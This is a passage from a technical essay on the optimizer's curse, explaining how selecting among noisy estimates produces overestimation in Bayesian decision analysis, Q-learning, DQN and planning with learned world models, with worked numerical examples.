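This resolution assumes that the planner knows the prior. Ben-Haim sets out the Bayesian remedy, then asks where the probability distributions are supposed to come from. Christian Smith, a former analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell (not the Smith of Smith and Winkler), develops that question into a full objection in *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019). He accepts that Bayesian methods are technically correct, but thinks that any particular prior is very hard to defend when the options are poorly understood, and that inventing one is often a "wrong-way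 reduction", a tidy procedure that replaces a messy problem with a worse one.

Smith's example is the mass treatment of children for intestinal worms in places where nearly all infections are light. Analysts make the case for treatment there by extrapolating from a study of a population with much heavier infections and additional types of worm. They adjust for the difference with discounts and assumed probabilities, which Smith doubts anyone can set reliably. He would rather favour options that look good under several models, distrust those that look good under only one, and gather more information.

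*A Paradox of Prior Probabilities* (Senn, 2012) gives a statistical reason to share this doubt. A wide normal prior specifies exactly how the effects of all drugs are distributed, even though it looks modest because it implies so little about any one drug. Establishing that distribution from data would take dozens of known true effects, and perhaps thousands.

In the discussion of Smith's post, one of his critics argued that a decision-maker always has a prior, whether stated or not. This is partly right, since ranking by raw scores gives the same order as using a prior so wide that it barely changes any score, and that prior is just as much of an assumption. The same critic pointed out that Smith's alternative has a similar curse. If an analyst picks the charity that looks good under the most models, the winner's count of models is also partly luck and will tend to be too high.

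The critics have a weaker answer when several reasonable priors favour different options. One suggested averaging the priors, but another participant objected that there are also several reasonable ways to average them. For plans A and B, a prior standard deviation of 3 favours A and one of 8 favours B. If nobody can say which is closer to the truth, the engineer can't use the calculation to choose between the plans. The engineer can still learn from it which unknown quantity matters, and that a more accurate estimate of B's return might be worth paying for.

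The objection is more serious when the options are few and dissimilar and their true values can't be learned quickly, as when a foundation compares worm treatment with AI safety research. A planner that generates thousands of motor sequences by one procedure can, at least in principle, collect the missing evidence.

### Estimating the prior from the candidates

Smith and Winkler use a hierarchical prior, which treats the mean and spread of the true returns as unknown and estimates them along with the returns. The scores then shrink towards a weighted average of a general prior mean and the mean of the list. Schuyler and Nieman (2007) also model the population from which an oil company's potential projects come.

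A reader's comment on Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrates this with ten boxes of gold coins. The first box is labeled 50, which is exact. Each of the other labels gives the true number of coins plus the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. These labels read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54, so five are higher than the first box's label, and the highest is 60.

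The nine labels have a mean of 48.6 and a variance of 71.5. The dice alone produce a variance of 66.5, which leaves only about 5 for real differences between the boxes. The weight on each label is therefore 5/71.5, or 0.07, and the 60 shrinks to 49.4. This is just below 50, so the first box is the right choice. Each of the nine boxes actually contained 45 coins, so 49.4 is still too high, because nine labels give only a rough estimate of the mean. But the prior mean and spread were both estimated from the labels, so neither had to be assumed.

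With a hierarchical prior, the other candidates do affect the forecast for the winner. Senn gives an example in which one compound has a measured effect of 3 and the others in its class average 1. The overall prior has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the error variance is one half. Without a hierarchy, the posterior mean of the top compound is 2, however many others there are. If all compounds in a class have the same true effect, it falls to 1.6 with one other compound and to about 1.01 with 99 others. If three-quarters of the prior variance lies within classes, 99 others raise it from 2 to about 2.2, because their results show that the class is better than the prior mean of 0.

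Senn finds it disturbing that the answer depends on how much of the variance is within classes and how much is between them, since an experiment on one class can't show how classes differ. This matters much less for a long list of plans, because their scores give the mean of their class, and subtracting the noise variance from the variance of the scores gives the variance within the class.

Unlike the owner of the boxes, a robot's engineers don't know s² and e², the variances of the plans' true returns and of the model's errors. From a list of predicted returns they can estimate only the sum s² + e², and the same sum could come from very different plans and an accurate model or from similar plans and a poor model. To separate the two, the engineers could execute a random sample of the candidate plans and compare the actual returns with the predicted ones. They also can't use the list to detect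 an error that all the predictions share, and shrinking the predictions towards their mean doesn't remove it.

Another difficulty arises when a score's noise level is related to the plan's true return. Chen (2022) notes that textbook methods for estimating a prior from the data assume no such relation. According to Chen, this assumption is inconsistent with the data in many applications, and imposing it can make decisions worse. In planning, it would fail if the model were least accurate for fast, forceful motions and those motions also tended to have higher returns. If noisy plans like B had a prior mean of 10 instead of 5, B's posterior mean would be 10.5, and B would beat A. Chen proposes methods that let the prior vary with the precision of the estimate.

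A single normal prior can also shrink the score of a truly exceptional plan too much, since it shrinks all equally noisy scores by the same proportion. *Breaking the Winner’s Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) addresses this in its model of company experiments by multiplying a common prior variance by a separate factor for each experiment and estimating these factors from the data. An outlying result can then keep more of its lead, which helps if the result is real but hurts if it comes from the kind of rare, bad error described above.

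### A prior that is too wide

A wide prior leaves much of the bias uncorrected, though it seems cautious and analysts who know little about their options tend to choose one. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* explains that the guarantee of zero disappointment holds only if the analyst's prior matches the distribution the true values come from.

The analyst multiplies the winning score's lead over the prior mean by a weight. If the prior mean is right and the errors are equally large, the remaining disappointment is that lead times the amount by which the analyst's weight exceeds the correct one. The table applies this to 1,000 plans whose true returns and errors both have a standard deviation of 5.

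| Assumed standard deviation of true returns | Weight on the score | Forecast for the winner, above the mean | Expected disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.20 | 4.6 | −6.9 |
| 5 (correct) | 0.50 | 11.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 18.3 | 6.9 |
| 20 | 0.94 | 21.6 | 10.1 |
| No shrinkage | 1.00 | 22.9 | 11.5 |

A prior twice as wide as it should be leaves 60% of the original disappointment, and one four times as wide leaves 88%. A prior half as wide as it should be makes the forecast 6.9 points too low.

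The proof of zero disappointment covers a very wide prior only when the true returns vary as much as that prior assumes. Such a prior hardly changes the scores, but in that situation little change is needed. If the true returns had a standard deviation of 20, the winning raw score would be only about 4 points too high, and the prior's slight shrinkage would remove the excess. The analyst in the table uses this prior on plans whose true returns are much closer together, so the shrinkage is too small.

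In every row of the table, the planner picks the same plan, because the scores are equally noisy and any amount of shrinkage preserves their order. When some scores are noisier than others, too wide a prior can also lead to the wrong choice. An engineer who assumed a prior standard deviation of 10 for plans A and B, when the correct value was 3, would calculate posterior means of about 9.95 for A and 10.6 for B. The engineer would then choose B, although its expected return is really 6.9 and A's is 9.5.

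## How does Q-learning compound the bias?

Q-learning takes the highest of several noisy estimates at every update and uses it to revise its estimates for earlier states. An overestimate therefore spreads to earlier states, and each further maximum can add to it. A planner that scores whole plans takes a single maximum, so its overestimate affects only one forecast.

### The update

Q-learning, which Watkins proposed in 1989, learns from experience without a model of the environment. For every state s and action a, it stores an action value Q(s, a), which estimates the total reward to come if the agent takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible. In this total, a reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γ^k, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, so later rewards count less.

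Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives a reward r and arrives in state s′. It then computes a target,

target = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over all actions a′ available in s′. The agent moves Q(s, a) part of the way towards this target, by a fraction called the step size.

Q-learning's target uses the maximum estimator, which is too high on average if errors can change which action ranks first. This bias arises because the same estimates both select the action and supply its value. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) identifies it with the optimizer's curse.

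The error in the target then becomes part of Q(s, a). When the agent next updates a state that leads to s, the inflated Q(s, a) is one of the values compared in the new maximum. The new target includes γ times any overestimate from s, plus any bias from choosing among the actions in s.

### The bias in one update

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how large the bias of a single target can be. They were trying to explain why Q-learning often failed when a neural network stored the action values, even if the network was able to represent good ones. In their calculation, the next state has m equally good actions, and the errors in their values are independent and uniformly distributed between −e and e. The target is then too high by an average of

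γ × e × (m − 1)/(m + 1)

The formula follows because m random points divide an interval of length 2e into m + 1 gaps with the same average length. The largest error is therefore 2e/(m + 1) below the upper limit e on average. Its average value is e(m − 1)/(m + 1), which the target multiplies by γ.

With ten actions, errors of up to 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the bias is 0.99 × 9/11, or 0.81. Before discounting, the bias is 1.42 standard deviations of the error, slightly less than the 1.54 for the best of ten normal errors.

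The bias is smaller if the actions differ in value, and zero if the best action's value exceeds all the others by more than 2e. Thrun and Schwartz expected the bias to be close to its maximum in navigation, where many movements lead to about equally good positions, and close to zero in games where few moves are good.

The number of actions can become very large when several agents act together. Four robots with ten actions each have 10,000 joint actions. For independent normal errors, *QSIM* (2026) derives an upper bound on the bias that grows with the square root of the number of agents, so the bound is twice as high for four robots as for one.

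### From 0.81 to 81

Suppose that every state has ten equally good actions and that fresh errors enter at every update. Let B be the average overestimate once it has stopped growing. A target then contains γB from the next state's inflated values and 0.81 from the new maximum, so

B = 0.99 × B + 0.81

which gives B = 0.81/0.01, or 81. If each step pays a reward between 0 and 1, no true value can exceed 100. Errors of at most 1 point can therefore produce an overestimate equal to 81% of the highest possible value.

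The bias takes many updates to build up. The table shows the overestimate after working backwards a given number of steps from a state with correct values.

| Steps backwards | Overestimate, γ = 0.9 | Overestimate, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 4.8 | 7.7 |
| 100 | 7.4 | 51 |
| No limit | 7.4 | 81 |

The 81 is a worst case, because it requires actions that are equally good in every state and errors that never average out. Q-learning converges to the correct values if the agent stores its values in a table, reduces the step size over time, and keeps trying every action in every state. A neural network usually retains some error, and training keeps changing that error.

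An experiment by Omura, Ota and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator*, comes close to the assumption of fresh errors. In a task with only a few states, they added new zero-mean noise to the action values each time they computed a target. Q-learning settled on values above the correct ones. When they replaced the maximum with an average over the actions that the current policy would take, the noise had little effect, so the overestimate came from taking the maximum over noisy values, not from noise alone.

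Lowering the discount factor can also reduce the overestimate in practice. Wagenbach and Sabatelli (2022), in *Factors of Influence of the Overestimation Bias of Q-Learning*, trained a neural network to balance a pole on a cart. With a discount factor of 0.999, the correct value of the starting state was about 181, and the network overestimated it by 1,459. With a discount factor of 0.97, the correct value was about 34, and the network overestimated it by only 3.5 and balanced the pole just as well. The factor 1/(1 − γ) fell from 1,000 to 33, but the overestimate fell by a factor of about 400, so the errors entering each update must have become smaller too. The results are preliminary, and a lower discount factor can do harm, since it can make a small early reward preferable to a large later one.

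### Errors that are not independent

Thrun and Schwartz assumed independent errors, but a neural network computes all its action values with many of the same weights, so its errors are usually related. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, proved a result that doesn't need independence. It concerns a state with m actions, at least two, that all have the same true value. The errors in the estimates add up to zero, and the average of their squares is C, which is greater than zero. The highest estimate is then too high by at least

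√(C/(m − 1))

This is true every time, not just on average. The estimates only have to be right on average across the actions, which is enough to guarantee a bias when the actions are equally good, though not in general.

The proof assumes the opposite, that every error is below b = √(C/(m − 1)), and derives a contradiction:

1. The errors add up to zero and are not all zero, so at least one is negative. At most m − 1 of them can be zero or positive. Let n be the number that are.
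2. These n errors add up to less than nb, and their squares to less than nb².
3. The negative errors must cancel them, so their sizes also add up to less than nb, and their squares to less than n²b².
4. All the squares together are therefore less than n(n + 1)b². Since n is at most m − 1, this is at most mC, but the squares add up to exactly mC.

The lower bound falls as the number of actions rises. This does not contradict the formula of Thrun and Schwartz, because the bound describes the most favourable arrangement of errors, in which one action is greatly underrated and all the others are slightly overrated. With ten actions and C = 1, one estimate is too low by 3 and the other nine are too high by a third. With 100 actions, the positive error is spread over 99 estimates, and each need be only 0.1 too high. Errors rarely follow this pattern, and the average bias usually rises with the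 number of actions.

Van Hasselt and colleagues also showed that the bias doesn't require noise in the data. They took ten actions that all had the same true value in any given state. For each action, they fitted a polynomial to the exact values at a different set of states. The highest of the ten polynomials was above the true value almost everywhere. More flexible polynomials, which passed through all the sampled values, had larger errors between those points and overestimated more.

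### Roulette

Van Hasselt's *Double Q-learning* (2010) used a model of roulette to show that noisy rewards can cause large overestimates even when a table stores each action's value separately. The player has 170 ways to bet $1, and nearly all of them lose 5.3 cents on average. Each bet returns the player to the same state. The player can also stop playing, which is worth $0 and is the best choice.

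The discount factor was 0.95, and each trial updated every action once. The step size was 1/n, where n is the number of updates so far. After 100,000 trials, Q-learning valued every bet at $22.63 to $22.67, so a player who followed these values would never leave the table.

A bet on a single number returns $36 about once in 38 spins, so a few early wins make some bets look very valuable. Every bet leads back to the same table, so every target contains 0.95 times the highest of these values. The inflated value therefore spreads to all the bets, which is why their estimated values differ by only 4 cents.

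The overestimate then declines very slowly. Once the random errors are small, each target is about 5% below the current estimate. Update n has a step size of 1/n, so it lowers the estimate by only 0.05/n of its value, and the overestimate shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−0.05). Halving it takes about a million times as many trials. Going from 100,000 trials to a million should reduce $22.65 to about $20.20, and van Hasselt (2011) reports in *Insights in Reinforcement Learning* that the values were still above $20 after a million trials.

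A step size of 1/n contributes to the problem because it gives the early, inflated targets as much weight as later ones. With a step size of 1/n^0.8, which gives recent targets more weight, Q-learning valued the bets at about $9.60 after 100,000 trials, which is still far too high.

The overestimate shrinks much faster in a task without loops. If one action leads to a state with several equally good bets, and the episode ends after the bet, quadrupling the data halves the overestimate. *ADDQ* (2025) proves a lower bound on the bias in such a task for any rule that explores enough. The bound rises with the variance of the rewards and the number of actions.

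Van Hasselt found the same problem with loops in a grid of nine squares, where each step pays −12 or +10 with equal probability and the goal pays 5. The agent often walked into a corner and kept bumping into the wall, which left it in the same square, just as a bet leaves a gambler at the table. On the same grid, Wagenbach and Sabatelli found an estimated value of about 14.75 for the starting square, whose correct value is 0.36. With a constant step size of 0.05, the overestimate was only about 0.1.

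### DQN on Atari games

For several years it was unclear whether the bias mattered outside small examples. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver tested this on DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning that Mnih and colleagues had published in 2015. DQN learned to play Atari video games from the screen. The games were deterministic, so noise in the rewards or transitions could not have caused overestimates.

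"Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning" compared DQN's value estimates, averaged over test phases of 125,000 steps, with the discounted rewards that the best learned policy actually collected. DQN overestimated in all 49 Atari games, by varying amounts. Because the comparison uses the learned policy's own return, it measures expected disappointment.

In two of the games, Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the estimates became extreme, and the scores dropped when the overestimation began. Unstable training could have caused both, but learning was much more stable with Double DQN, which differs from DQN only in that it selects the action in the target with a more recent copy of the network. This makes overestimation the more likely cause of the falling scores.

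These results are about a decade old, and researchers now use DQN mainly as a baseline, but overestimation is still a problem. Nagarajan and colleagues report that it persists in Double DQN, and *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026) lists a range of newer methods for reducing it.

### When does overestimation harm the policy?

As with whole plans, an error that is equal for all actions doesn't change which one the agent chooses. In Pong, DQN overestimated slightly and still played optimally. The policy gets worse if the overestimates differ enough between actions that an inferior one ranks highest.

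Overestimates can be uneven simply because some states offer more choice than others. Suppose one action leads to a state with a single option, worth 10 and correctly valued. Another leads to a state with ten options, each worth 9.5 and valued with errors of up to 1. The highest of those ten estimates averages 10.3, so an agent will usually prefer the worse state. In roulette, the overestimates were almost equal for all the bets, but the comparison that mattered was between betting and stopping, and the value of stopping was exact.

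Distance from the reward can have the same effect, even if every update adds the same bias. Thrun and Schwartz considered an agent that receives a reward of 1 on reaching a goal. The correct values fall with distance from the goal, and the agent reaches it by moving towards higher values. With a discount factor of 0.95, the value of the final move is 1, and the values of the two moves before it are 0.95 and 0.90. But with five equally good actions and errors of up to 0.1, each maximum adds 0.067 before discounting, and the values become 1, 1.013 and 1.026. They now rise with distance, so the agent has no reason to approach the goal. In this example, learning fails for any discount factor above about 0.94.

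Longer paths require more accurate values. Thrun and Schwartz calculated that on a 60-step path, even if an agent has learned all the later values correctly, the bias in valuing the first move can spoil the policy unless the errors stay below 0.0094, about 1% of the final reward. Their experiments fit the general pattern. A simulated robot with five actions had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. With the most successful learning method, the robot failed completely at a discount factor of 0.98. In one of the less successful networks, the action values were often too high by 10 or more, although no correct value could exceed 1.

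### How is this different from deliberate optimism?

Designers of learning agents sometimes inflate values on purpose. An agent that adds a bonus to actions it has rarely tried will try them more often, and the bonus shrinks as the agent gains experience. This method, known as optimism in the face of uncertainty, can speed up learning.

Q-learning's updates themselves cause overestimates, so even actions that the agent has tried many times can be overestimated. In roulette, a starting value of $0 is already optimistic because every bet loses money on average, yet after 100,000 trials the estimated values were far higher. The overestimates also don't direct the agent towards the states it knows least about.

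Overestimation can still accidentally help exploration. Omura and colleagues point out that an agent tends to select overrated actions, which corrects their values and broadens the range of actions it tries. They consider this useful early in training but harmful later, when the policy should be converging. Even early on, the correction can be slow if the action leads back to the same state, as it did for the agent in the corner of the grid.

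### Dynamic programming on an estimated model

The same maximum appears when a planner has a model and works backwards through it. Value iteration, a standard form of dynamic programming, computes the value of each state as

V(s) = max over a of [r̂(s, a) + γ × Σ p̂(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)]

where r̂ is the estimated reward and p̂ the estimated probability of arriving in s′. The planner repeats this calculation for all states until the values stop changing. With the true rewards and probabilities, the maximum causes no bias. With estimates, it favours actions whose rewards are too high, or whose chances of reaching a good state are too high, and the calculation carries the excess back to earlier states.

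The result V(s) is the highest predicted return of any policy in the estimated model, so taking a maximum at every step is equivalent to scoring every policy and taking one maximum at the end. Suppose a task has 100 steps with ten equally good actions at each, and the estimated rewards have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. Without discounting, working backwards adds an average error of 1.54 at each step, which makes the final value 154 too high on average. Scoring all 10^100 action sequences and picking the highest would give the same error. A planner that scored only 1,000 random sequences would overestimate by about 31. The bias compounds because maximizing at every step searches far more plans than such a planner does.

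Unlike Q-learning, value iteration adds no new errors when it repeats the calculation, and it keeps no inflated values from earlier in learning. Suppose a planner estimates the payouts of the 38 single-number roulette bets from 1,000 independent spins each. The best average will typically show a gain of about 34 cents per bet, although the true average is a loss of 5 cents. Since the player can repeat the bet indefinitely, a discount factor of 0.95 multiplies this gain by 20, and the planner values playing at nearly $7. With 100,000 spins per bet, even the best average will usually show a loss, so the planner will leave the table. After the same number of trials, Q-learning still valued each bet at more than $22.

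## What changes when a learned world model supplies the estimates?

With a learned world model, the optimizer's curse is only part of the gap between predicted and true return. A model can be right on average about each step and still predict returns that are wrong on average, even before the planner selects a plan. The model also scores every plan with the same parameters, and its errors are larger for some plans than for others. A search such as CEM can then move towards plans whose returns the model overestimates. The formulas for independent errors on a fixed list therefore give only a rough estimate of the disappointment.

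### Bias before any selection

In the roulette example, only the payouts were uncertain. The predicted return of any one bet was right on average, because it was a sum of unbiased payout estimates. A learned world model also predicts the next state, and feeding those predictions back into the model can bias the predicted return even when each one-step estimate is unbiased.

In a simple example, a system's state is a single number that starts at 1. Each step multiplies the state by *a*, and the plan earns a reward equal to the final state. The true value of *a* is 1, so the true return is 1. The model uses an estimate of *a* learned from data, which is normally distributed around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Its prediction for one step is unbiased, but its prediction for ten steps is the estimate raised to the tenth power, which averages about 1.52.

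Equal errors above and below the true value of a, which is 1, do not cancel over ten steps. An estimate of 1.1 gives a return of 2.59, which is 1.59 too high. An estimate of 0.9 gives 0.35, which is 0.65 too low. The imbalance grows quickly with the number of steps.

| Steps | True return | Average predicted return | Standard deviation of predicted return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
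| 5 | 1 | 1.10 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.52 | 1.67 |
| 20 | 1 | 5.09 | 18.3 |

Half of all fitted models predict a return below 1 at every horizon. The average prediction is high because some of the others predict far more than 1.

The bias comes from using the same wrong estimate of a at every step. If each step had its own independent, unbiased estimate, the product of the estimates would average exactly 1. The bias can also be pessimistic. If the reward were minus the final state, the true return would be −1 and the ten-step prediction would average −1.52.

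Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates*, analysed this kind of bias for tasks with finitely many states. The value of a fixed policy is

Y = (I − γP)⁻¹R

where R lists the expected reward in each state, P contains the transition probabilities and I is the identity matrix. Errors in R alone cause no bias, because Y is linear in R. But the inverse is equal to the infinite sum I + γP + γ²P² + …, which contains powers of P just as the ten-step prediction contains a power of a. Unbiased estimates of P can therefore give biased values.

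Mannor and colleagues showed that this bias shrinks faster than the random error in the values as the number of observations, n, grows. The bias falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, while the random error falls in proportion to 1/√n. In the ten-step example, four times as much data would halve the standard deviation of the estimate of a and cut the bias from 0.52 to 0.12.

"Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates" tested its approximations on the records of a mail-order company that had to decide which customers should receive each catalogue. A model fitted to all 164 million observations put the average value of a customer at $28.54 under the company's existing mailing policy. When the data were split into 250 parts and a model was fitted to each, the estimates averaged $28.65 with a standard deviation of $0.97, so the bias was negligible. The bias was larger at longer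 horizons. With 1.6 million observations per part, it averaged 0.4% of the true value at a discount factor of 0.98 and 2.4% at 0.996.

### Splitting the gap

The gap between the chosen plan's predicted and true returns has two parts:

gap = average error over all candidates + winner's extra error

The optimizer's curse is the winner's extra error, the amount by which the error in the chosen plan's score exceeds the average error across all the plans. The average error is not part of the curse, because a planner that picked a plan at random would have the same error on average. If the robot arm's model overestimated the 1,000 sequences by an average of 4 points, then 4 of the 14 points of disappointment would come from general overestimation and 10 from selection.

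The ten-step example illustrates both parts. Suppose the planner chooses between the ten-step plan, A, and a plan B that pays exactly 1, which the model predicts correctly. Both plans are worth 1. The planner picks A whenever the estimate of a is above 1, and the winning prediction averages 1.76, which is 0.76 too high. The average error over the two plans is 0.26, half of A's bias, so selection accounts for the other 0.50.

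Mannor and colleagues also measured the gap for an optimized policy. They fitted a model to 1% of the catalogue data, about 1.6 million observations, and found the mailing policy with the highest value in that model. They then valued the policy with a separate model fitted to the rest of the data. On average, the original model's forecast was too high by 6.3% of the best policy's value of $33.59. With about the same amount of data, the bias for the company's existing policy was only 0.4%, so selection probably caused most of the 6.3%. The comparison is approximate because the two policies visit different states.

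To measure the split in their own system, the robot's engineers would have to execute some randomly picked candidates as well as the winners.

### One set of parameters scores every plan

An error in a shared parameter usually affects some plans more than others. If the model underestimates friction, it will overrate plans that slide the block onto the mark and underrate plans that rely on friction to stop the block.

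Suppose 1,000 plans are equally good, and friction is the only thing the model gets wrong. The error in each predicted return is c × e, where e is the error in the friction estimate and c is the plan's sensitivity to friction. Let e be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let c be evenly spread from −1 to 1. The plan with the highest predicted return is always at one end of the range of c, and its predicted return is too high by the size of e, which averages 0.80. Independent normal errors with the same average variance would make the highest predicted return about 1.87 too high on average. With a million plans, the 0.80 would hardly change, because the extra plans share the same friction error.

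Sharing parameters therefore reduces the disappointment in this example, but it also makes the planner repeat its mistakes. It would favour a different plan for each new list if the errors were independent, but one wrong friction estimate makes it pick the same kind of plan in every search. Until the engineers refit the model, it keeps choosing the kind whose predicted return depends most on the mistake.

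### Errors grow with the horizon and away from the data

In the table for the ten-step example, the error spread rises from 0.10 when the model predicts one step ahead to 1.67 when it predicts ten. Even among plans of the same length, errors build up faster in some than in others. Moving the arm through empty space may be easy to predict, while a slight error about when it touches the block can change the rest of the predicted trajectory. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a method that learns how much model error accumulates around each state and plans fewer steps ahead where the error is larger. In its experiments, this made policy learning more efficient.

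Predictions are also worse where the model has little data. Mannor and colleagues avoided the extreme case by considering only actions that the company had already tried in each state. A planner that uses a neural network usually has no such restriction. The network returns a prediction for any input, including motor commands far stronger than any in its training data, and its accuracy there depends on how well it happens to extrapolate. Plans with large errors then have an unfair advantage in the ranking, as the noisy plan did among ten equally good ones.

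For this reason, a low average error on test data does not guarantee good planning. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three trained versions of LeWorldModel, a learned world model, using the same planner on identical episodes. Long-horizon planning worked best with the version that had the worst one-step predictions. That version succeeded in 23 episodes where the version released by LeWorldModel's developers failed, and the reverse happened in only 2. One suggested explanation is that a more accurate model makes the planner's scores change more steeply as the actions change, which pushes the planner toward nearly maximal actions. The three versions also differed in how much past context they used, so the experiment does not establish that greater accuracy caused the worse planning.

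### A search that moves towards high scores

CEM uses each round's scores to decide where to sample the next round's plans, so it selects repeatedly. Among equally good plans with normally distributed errors, the top 10% by score are overrated by an average of 1.75 standard deviations. A small change in the actions usually changes a neural network's prediction only slightly, so neighbouring plans tend to have similar errors. If the top plans lie close together, the next round therefore tends to start with candidates that are already overrated, and CEM again keeps the most overrated of them. If neighbouring plans had unrelated errors, the new candidates would not be overrated before selection.

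Gradient planners calculate how the predicted return changes with each action and adjust the actions to increase it, so the number of candidates is not a useful measure of selection. Suppose a push differs in force from the usual push by x, and its true return is 80 − x², which makes the usual push best. The model predicts 80 − x² + bx, where b is an error that averages zero over refits on fresh data. The predicted return is therefore unbiased for every push.

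If b is 4, the predicted return peaks at x = 2, where the model predicts 84 and the true return is 76. The disappointment is 8 points and the regret is 4. If b is −4, the planner chooses x = −2, with the same disappointment and regret. The disappointment is b²/2 and the regret is b²/4, so doubling b quadruples both. A planner limited to pushes within 0.5 of the usual one would choose x = 0.5 when b is 4, for a disappointment of 2 points and a regret of 0.25.

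In this example, the disappointment is the error b multiplied by b/2, the amount by which the error changes the plan. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023) derive a general correction from this interplay between fitting and optimizing in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*. It applies to decisions valued on the same data that produced them. They tested it on a 40-dimensional portfolio problem with 100 observations. The uncorrected values were too optimistic, while the corrected ones were accurate enough to identify the best setting of the optimization method. The correction is an approximation for small estimation errors, so it cannot be expected to fix predictions that are badly wrong in unfamiliar states.

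Repeated selection also makes it harder to separate the model's average error from the winner's extra error. If CEM's last round consists of pushes close to x = 2, their scores are all about 8 points too high. An engineer who averaged the error over only these pushes would conclude that the model generally overestimates returns and that selection added almost no error. The average error has to be calculated over plans drawn before any scoring, such as those in the first round.

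### Lucky noise and unfamiliar regions

A plan can have the highest predicted return because the errors in this particular fit happened to favour it, or because the search reached a region where the model is systematically wrong. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) make a similar distinction in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. Under Goodhart's law, a statistical regularity tends to collapse when people use it for control. In the regressional form, choosing the highest value of an imperfect measure also selects for the noise in that measure, as in the optimizer's curse. In the extremal form, selection pushes the system into a region where the usual relation between the measure and the goal no longer holds.

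Suppose all the robot's training data come from gentle pushes, which make the block slide. A hard push would tip it over. A model trained on this data may predict that harder pushes slide the block faster, and so give a hard push a very high score. If the engineers collected more data on gentle pushes and refitted the model, lucky errors would change from one fit to the next. But every fit could still overrate the hard push, because none of the data would show a block tipping over.

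*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional and extremal errors to interpolation and extrapolation. It considers regressional errors the easiest to deal with because Bayesian shrinkage can correct them, at least if the prior is right. Extremal errors are harder to anticipate because the system's behaviour can change sharply once optimization leaves the familiar range. For example, a prior based on gentle pushes can't be used to predict when the block will tip.

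Noise can do serious harm even without any such change. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a measure as the goal plus a random discrepancy. If the discrepancy is normally distributed, the effect is weak. If it follows a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal are negatively related among the top scores, so a higher score there tends to mean a worse result.

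Noise can also lead the planner into unfamiliar regions. In the pushing example, the error b averages zero over refits, but in any one fit it moves the planner away from the usual push, perhaps far enough to tip the block. If it does, the winning plan's extra error includes both the lucky error and the systematic one.

### Can an imperfect model rank every policy correctly?

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines model exploitation in terms of ranking. It compares two transition models, T and T′, which give the probability of each next state after each action. One can be the real environment and the other a learned model. Both use the same reward function. Let J be the expected discounted return of a policy. The pair is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

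J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

In other words, the two models rank the two policies in opposite orders. Such a reversal is different from disappointment. A model that overestimates every policy's return by the same amount causes disappointment without reversing any ranking. If a model reversed the order of two terrible policies, it would be exploitable even if no planner ever chose either one.

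The main result applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning that it includes some policy that gives every action a positive probability, along with all policies whose probabilities differ slightly from it. On such a set, any two transition models are exploitable unless they rank all the policies identically or at least one gives every policy the same return. A simplified model that treats some policies with different true returns as equally good must therefore also reverse the order of some other pair, unless it gives every policy the same return.

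The proof uses how the return changes with the action probabilities. At any policy, each model has a direction of change that raises the return fastest. If these directions differ at some policy, some small change to that policy raises the return under one model and lowers it under the other, so the policies before and after the change form a reversed pair. If the directions agree everywhere in the open set, the formula for the return implies that the two models rank all policies in the same order. The result also covers the set of nearly optimal policies and the set of nearly deterministic ones, so it still holds when the planner is restricted to either set.

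The paper's result does not cover a fixed list of 1,000 action sequences, because such a list contains no open set. If the true returns on the list all differ, a model ranks every sequence correctly as long as each predicted return is off by less than half the smallest difference between true returns. The paper gives no general condition that guarantees safety on finite sets, and its example shows that one kind of guarantee that holds for reward functions fails for transition models. However, the example is harmless to a planner, because its three policies rank in the same order under every possible transition model.

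The theorem also assumes finitely many states and actions, so it does not directly apply to a robot arm with continuous positions and speeds. And it says nothing about the size of the reversals, which may be too small to matter. The paper therefore adds a tolerance, ε. A pair of models is ε-exploitable only if two policies are reversed and differ by more than ε under both models. For rewards between 0 and 1, this cannot happen if the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

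H = ((1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ))/2

where δ is the largest difference between the models' next-state probabilities for any state and action, measured by total variation distance. With δ = 0.01 and a tolerance of 1 point, H is 11 steps. Extending it to 101 steps requires a δ of 0.0001, so a roughly ninefold increase in the horizon takes a model that is 100 times as accurate.

A simple example shows that the limit cannot be any higher in general. A machine earns 1 point per step until it breaks, and nothing after that. In reality, setting A never breaks it and setting B breaks it with a probability of 1% per step, but the model swaps the two settings. With an effective horizon of 11, the model predicts returns of 11 for B and 10 for A, while the true returns are 10 and 11. A planner that trusts the model picks B, so its disappointment and regret are 1 point each. With a discount factor of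 0.99, the effective horizon is 100, and B's predicted return is 100 but its true return is about 50.

The limit is hard to use with a learned model because δ is the worst error over all states and actions. If the model is completely wrong about a single action in one unfamiliar state, δ is 1 and H falls to 1 + ε, even if no good plan goes near that state.

### Why a shorter planning horizon can help

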